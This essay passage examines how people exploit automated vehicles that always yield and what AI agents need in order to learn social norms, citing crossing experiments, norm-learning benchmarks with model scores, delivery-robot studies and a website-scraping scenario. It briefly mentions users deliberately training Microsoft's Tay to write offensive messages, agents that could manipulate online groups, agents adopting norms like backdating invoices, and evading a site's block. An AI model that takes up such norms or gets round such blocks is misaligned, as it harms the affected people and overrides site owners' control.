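Şahin, Hemesath and Boll (2022), in *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians*, tested whether the presence of other people restrains someone who knows that a car will stop. Thirty-six people in virtual-reality headsets earned points by delivering pizzas across a busy street. They could step into a gap of about 3 seconds in the traffic or wait for the road to clear. The researchers told them that automated cars would always yield and that human drivers might not.

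In a study by Şahin and colleagues, participants crossed about 73% of the time in front of an automated car and 26% of the time in front of a human-driven one. They could also gesture to ask a human driver to stop, which worked half the time. When the researchers compared only trials in which the two types of car posed a similar risk, participants crossed 71% and 72% of the time, respectively. People seem to have responded to the risk rather than to the automation itself. This second comparison is less reliable because the researchers selected the trials partly based on what participants had done.

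The table shows how the chance of crossing varied with who else was there, averaged over both types of car.

| Other person at the roadside | Chance of crossing |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 38% |
| Mother and child, waiting | 39% |
| Police officer | 16% |
| Pedestrian who walks into the road | 74% |

The police officer had a large effect, even though officers caught people only half the time and those caught lost only the points for that delivery. The effect of the other pedestrian is less surprising, because that pedestrian stopped the traffic and participants could follow. The mother and child made no overall difference, but most participants said that in real life they would obey the rules in front of children and police. An animated character's disapproval is probably easier to ignore.

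### Experience, speed and onlookers

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because some people were surer than others that the vehicle would stop. Şahin and colleagues' participants knew it from the instructions, and Oslo's commuters could learn it by riding past the shuttle every day. Many of the others had doubts, and even a small doubt makes waiting sensible. Fowler, whose account Pixel Envy quotes, had good reason to doubt after filming Waymo cars that failed to yield.

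The faster a vehicle is moving, the more dangerous it is to assume wrongly that it will yield. Anyone can safely test a vehicle moving at 0.2 metres per second, and a cyclist can easily steer around a shuttle. Fowler's crosswalk is on a road with a 35 mph limit, where the same test could be fatal. We should therefore expect people to take advantage of automated vehicles first in car parks, shared spaces and slow city-centre traffic.

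Onlookers may matter more than the experiment suggests. Someone who stepped in front of a Norwegian shuttle delayed a steward and perhaps some passengers, all of whom could see who had done it. An empty robotaxi has nobody on board to be delayed or to show annoyance. If that difference matters, people might treat empty robotaxis worse than the shuttles, even if both were equally certain to stop.

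Researchers could test these explanations by filming the same streets before robotaxis arrive in a city, then again three months and a year later. They would count how often people step out before an approaching car starts to slow. If Millard-Ball is right, people should do this more often in front of robotaxis as time passes, especially on slow streets with many regular commuters. An increase in front of ordinary cars as well would be more worrying, because people would have carried the habit over to drivers who might not stop.

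### Remedies and who would lose

Changing Lanes' *Robotaxis Have a Bullying Problem* argues that many small delays could eventually add up to urban gridlock, as cyclists stop checking before they merge and delivery drivers double-park in front of robotaxis. Passengers answering emails might not mind the delays, but a parent rushing to collect a child from daycare would. The field evidence so far shows nothing close to gridlock. But robotaxis are still rare in most cities, so it makes sense to consider remedies before habits form.

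A car could occasionally refuse to yield. In the crossing game, if the car keeps going slightly more than 2% of the time, the pedestrian does better on average by waiting. But the threat is credible only if the car sometimes carries it out, and then it will eventually hit someone. Soni and Fox discuss replacing the collision with a milder penalty, such as passing uncomfortably close, but a milder penalty has to happen more often. With the other payoffs unchanged, the car has to keep going in more than 2/(2 + *loss*) of encounters, where *loss* is what the pedestrian loses if both go. If the loss is 3 for a close pass instead of 100 for a collision, the car has to keep going in more than 40% of encounters.

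A car that frightened pedestrians that often would be intolerable. It would most endanger people who weren't trying to exploit it, such as small children and people who can't see it coming or move out of the way quickly. People with the right of way would lose too. Fowler was stuck on a small median halfway across the road, and cars still drove past.

A milder kind of assertiveness, in which the car sets off promptly when it is its turn but still stops for anyone in its path, is much easier to defend. The Wall Street Journal has reported that Waymo's cars have already become more assertive. If the company limited this to moments when its cars had priority, it would mainly disadvantage drivers like Rojas, who would otherwise have gone out of turn.

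Enforcement against jaywalking would probably work where police were present, judging from the pizza experiment. But police can't watch every kerb, and if the cars' own cameras were used instead, robotaxi companies would be recording and reporting people for walking across a street. Enforcement would mostly burden people who walk, especially where crossings are far apart. The case for enforcement against drivers who take a robotaxi's turn at a stop sign is stronger. They are breaking a rule that already exists, and human drivers who wait their turn also benefit when others follow it.

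Street design could favour either pedestrians or vehicles. Millard-Ball describes one approach that keeps traffic moving by removing crosswalks and putting fences along the pavement. If the nearest crossing were 100 metres away, someone going to a shop directly opposite would have to walk an extra 200 metres, which takes almost two and a half minutes at a normal pace. That is a long detour to avoid delaying a car by a few seconds, and it would be much harder for someone who has difficulty walking.

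The other approach is to give the busiest streets to pedestrians and have cars drop people off at the edge of the district. Passengers and deliveries would take longer to reach the door, and people who can't walk far would need an exemption. But pedestrians could cross without relying on cars to yield, and Millard-Ball expects some trips to shift to walking and cycling anyway. Pedestrian streets are the better choice for crowded centres, where cars would have to go slowly in any case. Elsewhere, cities should wait for evidence that pedestrians are actually obstructing robotaxis before putting up fences. The clearest sign of a change so far is a survey of cyclists in Oslo.

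## What general AI agents would need

In Oslo, commuters could learn how the shuttle behaved by riding past it every day. A general AI agent, which answers email, buys things or uses websites on someone's behalf, must instead learn what people expect of it. Gillian Hadfield, who studies law and economics at Johns Hopkins University, calls this ability normative competence. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, including Hadfield, 2026) describes it as noticing disapproval, working out what caused it, and adjusting both one's own behaviour and one's reactions to other people's. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) argues that self-driving cars and remote AI workers could both break norms that people maintain, because they take over roles people used to fill.

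The failures on the road suggest dividing the ability more finely. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Ability | Failure on the road | Failure in an agent that handles email |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing that a norm applies | Missing that an oncoming driver in Pittsburgh expects to turn first | Forwarding a message that the sender meant in confidence |
| Telling a norm from a regularity | Slowing in tunnels because everyone else does | Ending with a joke because the last three senders did |
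| Acting on the norm | Accepting another driver's offer after it has expired | Congratulating a client a month late |
| Signalling intent | Stopping beside a family without showing whether it will stay stopped | Cancelling a meeting without telling the people who prepared for it |
| Reading disapproval | Treating a honk as noise | Taking a curt reply for agreement |
| Knowing when to refuse | Passing a school bus because other cars do | Backdating an invoice because the office always has |

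### Norms as patterns of disapproval

In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) define norms by how people react to behaviour. People follow a convention because of precedent, as when they answer the phone with "hello". A behaviour is a norm if people across a society habitually approve of it or disapprove of the alternative, even with something as mild as a honk.

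Bicchieri defines a norm by what people believe about one another. An agent can't observe those beliefs, but it can hear a honk or read a complaint, so the definition based on disapproval is easier to build into software. Both definitions count the Pittsburgh left as a norm and leave out the slowdown in tunnels. But disapproval is a poor guide to norms that nearly everyone follows. An agent that relied on honks would find little evidence that drivers shouldn't park across a fire station's doors, because hardly anyone does it.

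People also learn from disapproval that they only witness or hear about later, so an agent needn't make every mistake itself. But a newcomer has to recognise disapproval first. Leibo and colleagues describe how Briggs, an anthropologist who lived with Inuit people in northern Canada, missed repeated warnings about showing emotion in public, so the hosts had to give stronger and stronger ones. An agent could likewise miss disapproval by reading "Thanks, noted" as thanks.

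Learning from disapproval also lets people teach an agent bad behaviour on purpose. In 2016, users coordinated to train Microsoft's chatbot Tay to write offensive messages. Leibo and colleagues suggest that developers check which users are trustworthy, and that a system could learn a new norm straight away but act on it only after passing safety tests. This delay would matter little for traffic customs that last for decades, but an agent new to an office might be rude for its first weeks because it couldn't yet act on the norms it had learned.

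### Inferring rules from what people give up

An agent can also learn norms without seeing any disapproval. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, simulated a small community whose members collect apples, own land and share a river that needs cleaning. A newcomer starts with 68 candidate rules, such as not taking apples from other people's land, and gives each a 5% chance of being in force. It assumes that everyone else knows the rules and follows them while otherwise pursuing their own interests. When someone passes up an easy reward, the newcomer considers it more likely that a rule forbids taking it.

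This simplified example uses the model's settings where possible. The newcomer watches a farmer choose between two apples. One is close by on a neighbour's land and is worth 1 point. The other is on the farmer's own land, two steps further away, and is worth about 0.8 because of the delay. The farmer loses 1 point for breaking a rule, so a rule against taking the neighbour's apple would reduce its value to 0.

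The model assumes that people usually pick the better option but sometimes don't. The probability of each choice is proportional to *e* raised to the power of its value. The chance that the farmer walks to the apple on their own land is therefore

- without the rule: *e*^0.8 / (*e*^0.8 + *e*^1) = 45%
- with the rule: *e*^0.8 / (*e*^0.8 + *e*^0) = 69%.

The farmer walks to their own apple, which is 1.53 times as likely if the rule exists as if it doesn't. By Bayes' theorem, the newcomer multiplies the odds of the rule by 1.53. The odds start at 1 to 19, so the probability rises from 5% to about 7.5%. After 14 such choices it passes 95%, the point at which the newcomer starts to obey. If the next farmer takes a neighbour's apple, the probability falls to 92%, and the newcomer stops obeying until it has seen two more farmers choose their own apples.

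In the main experiment, the newcomer watched three experienced agents who followed five rules. After 300 steps it had accepted 83% of the real rules on average, whereas earlier methods based on trial and error took millions of steps. But only 32% of the rules it accepted were real. Some of the false rules were about situations that never arose. For example, it concluded that nobody may move when the river is more than 55% dirty, because the others always cleaned the river before it got that dirty.

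The newcomer also missed a real rule that was hard to follow. Farmers had to pay the agent who cleaned the river, but they often failed to catch up with the agent to do so. The newcomer gave this rule a probability of only about 40%.

The model could make both mistakes on the road. Drivers who slow down in Pittsburgh's tunnels lose time, so the model could easily mistake the habit for a norm. If it observed London side roads, where most turning drivers don't give way, it would probably infer that nobody expects them to. The model can't recognise a norm that most people break, because it assumes that most people comply. Evidence of disapproval would help with both mistakes, and Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan note that their framework could include it.

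In another experiment, three newcomers with no experienced agents to watch gradually agreed on their own rules, many of them pointless, such as not moving while facing east. Each newcomer treated the others' behaviour as evidence of rules that didn't yet exist. Companies whose agents learn mainly from other agents could see similar results.

### Tests of language models

Many tests of social knowledge present familiar situations through multiple-choice questions or first-person video. A language model can do well on these by reproducing material from its training data. Li and colleagues therefore invented 50 arbitrary norms for NormGym, a simulated world of small places such as cafés and shops. One norm might require a queue to zigzag, and another might reserve a door for people in a certain colour of shirt.

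The model controls a newcomer among five to nine other characters and has 200 steps to work out the norm. Anyone who breaks the norm gets a red X for one step. The newcomer then does new tasks without further learning. It succeeds at a task only if it finishes without ever breaking the norm, and the shortest route always breaks it.

| Newcomer | Success in the same place | Success in a new place |
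|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| Best person on each norm | 88.0% | 88.0% |

Telling GPT-5.6 Sol the norm removed about five-sixths of its failures in the same place, so it mainly struggled to learn the norm rather than to follow it. The human figure shows that people can solve the tasks, but it overstates how well an average person would do, because Li and colleagues took the best result for each of 25 norms.

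The models learned mostly from their own mistakes, less from seeing others get a red X, and almost nothing from seeing others behave acceptably. GPT-5.6 Sol, in one case, had inferred that nobody may move within six squares of someone from another group. It then saw other characters make 173 such moves without getting a red X, but kept the rule until it got a red X itself. A car that learned this way would have to make mistakes that annoy people in every new city before it could adapt. Training a smaller model on some of the norms raised its success on other norms from 0% to 13.7%, but it still learned almost nothing from other characters' behaviour.

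Li and colleagues also tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol could distinguish a norm from a regularity. They took eight norms it had followed perfectly and gave all the other characters an extra habit that nobody enforced. The model never mistook the habit for the norm, and its score stayed perfect on six of the eight norms.

*Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026), which Hadfield also co-authored, found much more copying. In the experiment, a newcomer agent answers difficult exam questions and can improve its answers by discussing them with two other agents. These agents share their reasoning only if the newcomer follows a hidden norm, such as replacing "because" with the invented word "brimble". Otherwise they answer "No response."

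A newcomer agent that could only look back at past discussions rarely learned the group's norm. It did much better with an extra component that studied the other agents' messages and edited the newcomer's to match. But the better this component followed the norm, the more it copied habits that belonged to only one of the agents. When the researchers limited answers to 200 words and gave the agents long-winded habits, such as starting with a sonnet, the component kept copying them. With the strongest model, Gemma 4 31B, both accuracy and norm-following fell by more than half. Children, by contrast, copy fewer unnecessary actions when copying has a downside.

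The two studies probably differ partly because they gave different feedback. A red X appears right after the offending move, while "No response" could be a reaction to anything in the message. Copying everything is reasonable at first, but a person who kept getting silence would soon try dropping one habit at a time. They might also notice that a habit only one agent has can't be a rule both follow. An email agent is much more likely to get silence than a red X, so the second study is probably the better guide to how it would perform.

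### Learning bad norms

Neither study tests whether a model would refuse to follow a harmful norm, since all the norms in both studies are harmless. An agent that became better at learning norms could also become better at learning bad ones. In an office where everyone backdates invoices and resents anyone who doesn't, the agent would see consistent behaviour backed by disapproval, which is the evidence it should look for when learning a norm.

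The agent therefore needs reasons from outside the group, such as the law or the interests of the people the invoices deceive. A car also needs such reasons when most drivers around it break a traffic law. Wynn and colleagues raise a related concern that agents skilled at fitting in could use that skill to manipulate online groups.

### Acting in time

An agent can correctly identify a norm and still act on it too late. Both studies proceed in turns, so responding slowly doesn't hurt a model's results. But the language models in the Tsinghua crossing game were too slow to play against people in real time.

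For *Walking with Robots*, Brown, Pelikan and Broth (2026) recorded six hours of video of cleaning robots among passengers at a major European airport and closely analysed 40 fragments. In one, a robot heads for the gap between the first two people in a café queue. They step apart to let it through, but it stops and wiggles from side to side. One of them makes the gap even wider. The robot then turns away and goes around the queue, and the third person has to move too.

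A person would have recognised the queue and gone around it from the start. But once people had made room, driving through promptly would have caused less trouble than ignoring their offer. The right action changed within a few seconds, so a rule like "never cut through a queue" wouldn't have been enough.

In another fragment, a robot stops in front of a mother and child. When they start to walk around it, it sets off towards their new path, and they have to hurry past. A robot also drives between a couple and their luggage outside a toilet, and they have to grab their bags.

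Brown and colleagues chose fragments that reveal problems, so the fragments can't show how often those problems occur. Nobody had designed the robots for social interaction. A language model that can interpret images could probably identify the queue in a photograph. But if that took three seconds, a robot moving at walking pace, about 1.3 metres per second, would travel nearly 4 metres in that time.

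The passengers' patience also hid much of the trouble, because the robots mostly avoided collisions and people went on their way. In *Opening Up Human-Robot Collaboration*, Reeves, Pelikan and Cantarutti (2025) similarly found, in about six hours of video of food delivery robots in two English towns, that passers-by continually adjusted their paths to suit the robots. A company that looked only at completed deliveries would miss this work. It could just as easily miss the work of an employee who rewrites an agent's tactless emails before anyone else sees them.

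### How far the comparison with driving holds

People in offices and online settle some of the same questions as drivers, such as who goes first and who has to wait. Two colleagues who start speaking at once, like two drivers at Sugden's bridge, need a shared expectation to avoid an awkward silence or a collision. An agent that copies how office workers usually behave will pick up their regularities along with their norms, as a car does when it copies human drivers.

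Roads are an unusually good place to learn norms because feedback can be quick and its cause is usually clear. A driver who offends someone may hear a horn within a second. An email agent that writes too bluntly may get no reaction until the client leaves months later. By then the agent will have sent thousands of other messages, and nobody may know which one made the client leave.

A car also has few possible actions. It can change its speed or direction and use its lights and horn, while an email can contain any words. Most traffic customs also have a written law behind them that a car programmed to be cautious can fall back on, but few offices have written rules about whom to copy into a message.

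Automated cars can also often get context more easily than chatbots can, because their sensors detect most of what a human driver would see. Leibo and colleagues point out that a chatbot often lacks information about who is using it, why they are asking or who else will read the answer. That information matters because a joke that suits a comedy club could be unacceptable in a kindergarten.

In other ways, driving is harder. A car has to respond within a second or two, and a mistake can kill someone. An email agent can usually take a minute to think, save a draft, or ask its user whether a message sounds rude. It can also explain itself in a sentence, while a car has to make its intentions clear by braking. Waiting is usually safer for an email agent too, because most emails can wait an hour without the delay seeming to mean anything, while a car that stops in the road may seem to be yielding.

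On balance, norms are easier to learn on roads than in offices, but harder to act on. Success with cars therefore isn't good evidence that an office agent will learn what people expect. Its developer can worry less about reaction time, but has to put much more effort into finding out what people thought of the agent's behaviour, which means asking them, because most won't complain.

### A website with no posted rule

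Suppose a woman asks an agent to find every mention of her surname on a local history society's website. The site has 3,000 pages of parish records, no search box and no posted rule on automated access. A person spending 20 seconds on each page would need almost 17 hours, while the agent could request ten pages a second and finish in five minutes.

No posted rule forbids the agent from collecting pages from the society's site, but probably only because the volunteers never considered it. The agent should notice that it is sharing a small server with other visitors and that the society pays for the server. Other programs probably collect pages from the site too, but the agent can't tell from that pattern whether the volunteers mind.

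A considerate agent could request one page every five seconds and finish in about four hours. It could explain what it is doing in a note attached to each request, and include contact details for the person responsible. This is like a car braking early, because the volunteers can see what the agent is going to do and can object.

Even this pace may be considerate only while agents are rare. If 1,000 people sent agents to the site at once, the agents would together request 200 pages a second. Human visitors never needed a norm for this because they read slowly. The agent therefore can't rely only on what a polite person would do, and should slow down further if the site starts responding more slowly.

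Suppose the site starts returning errors after 600 pages. The server may be overloaded, or the volunteers may have blocked the agent. A pedestrian in Leeds had a similar problem working out why a car had slowed, but had only seconds to decide. The agent can stop, write to the society and tell the woman why the search will take longer. If the volunteers have blocked it, it should not use a different network address to get around the block, even if she asks it to.

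Some people would object that blocks like this are often crude. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) argues that anti-bot rules date from an earlier technology, and that people should ordinarily be able to use services through agents they have authorised. In return, it proposes that agents disclose whom they act for and why. Websites would disclose how they treat agents and justify any restriction by actual or reasonably expected harm. These are sensible proposals for lawmakers and website owners, but they don't entitle an agent to decide for itself that a particular block is unjustified, especially when it can ask the person who set it.

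The volunteers also need a way to object when an agent doesn't ask. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes tools for tracing an agent's actions to a responsible person or company, and systems for detecting and remedying harm. If each request carried a verified identity, the volunteers could report an agent as a pedestrian can report a car by its number plate. The developer would then hear some of the disapproval that drivers express by honking, and could use it to change how its agents treat other small websites.
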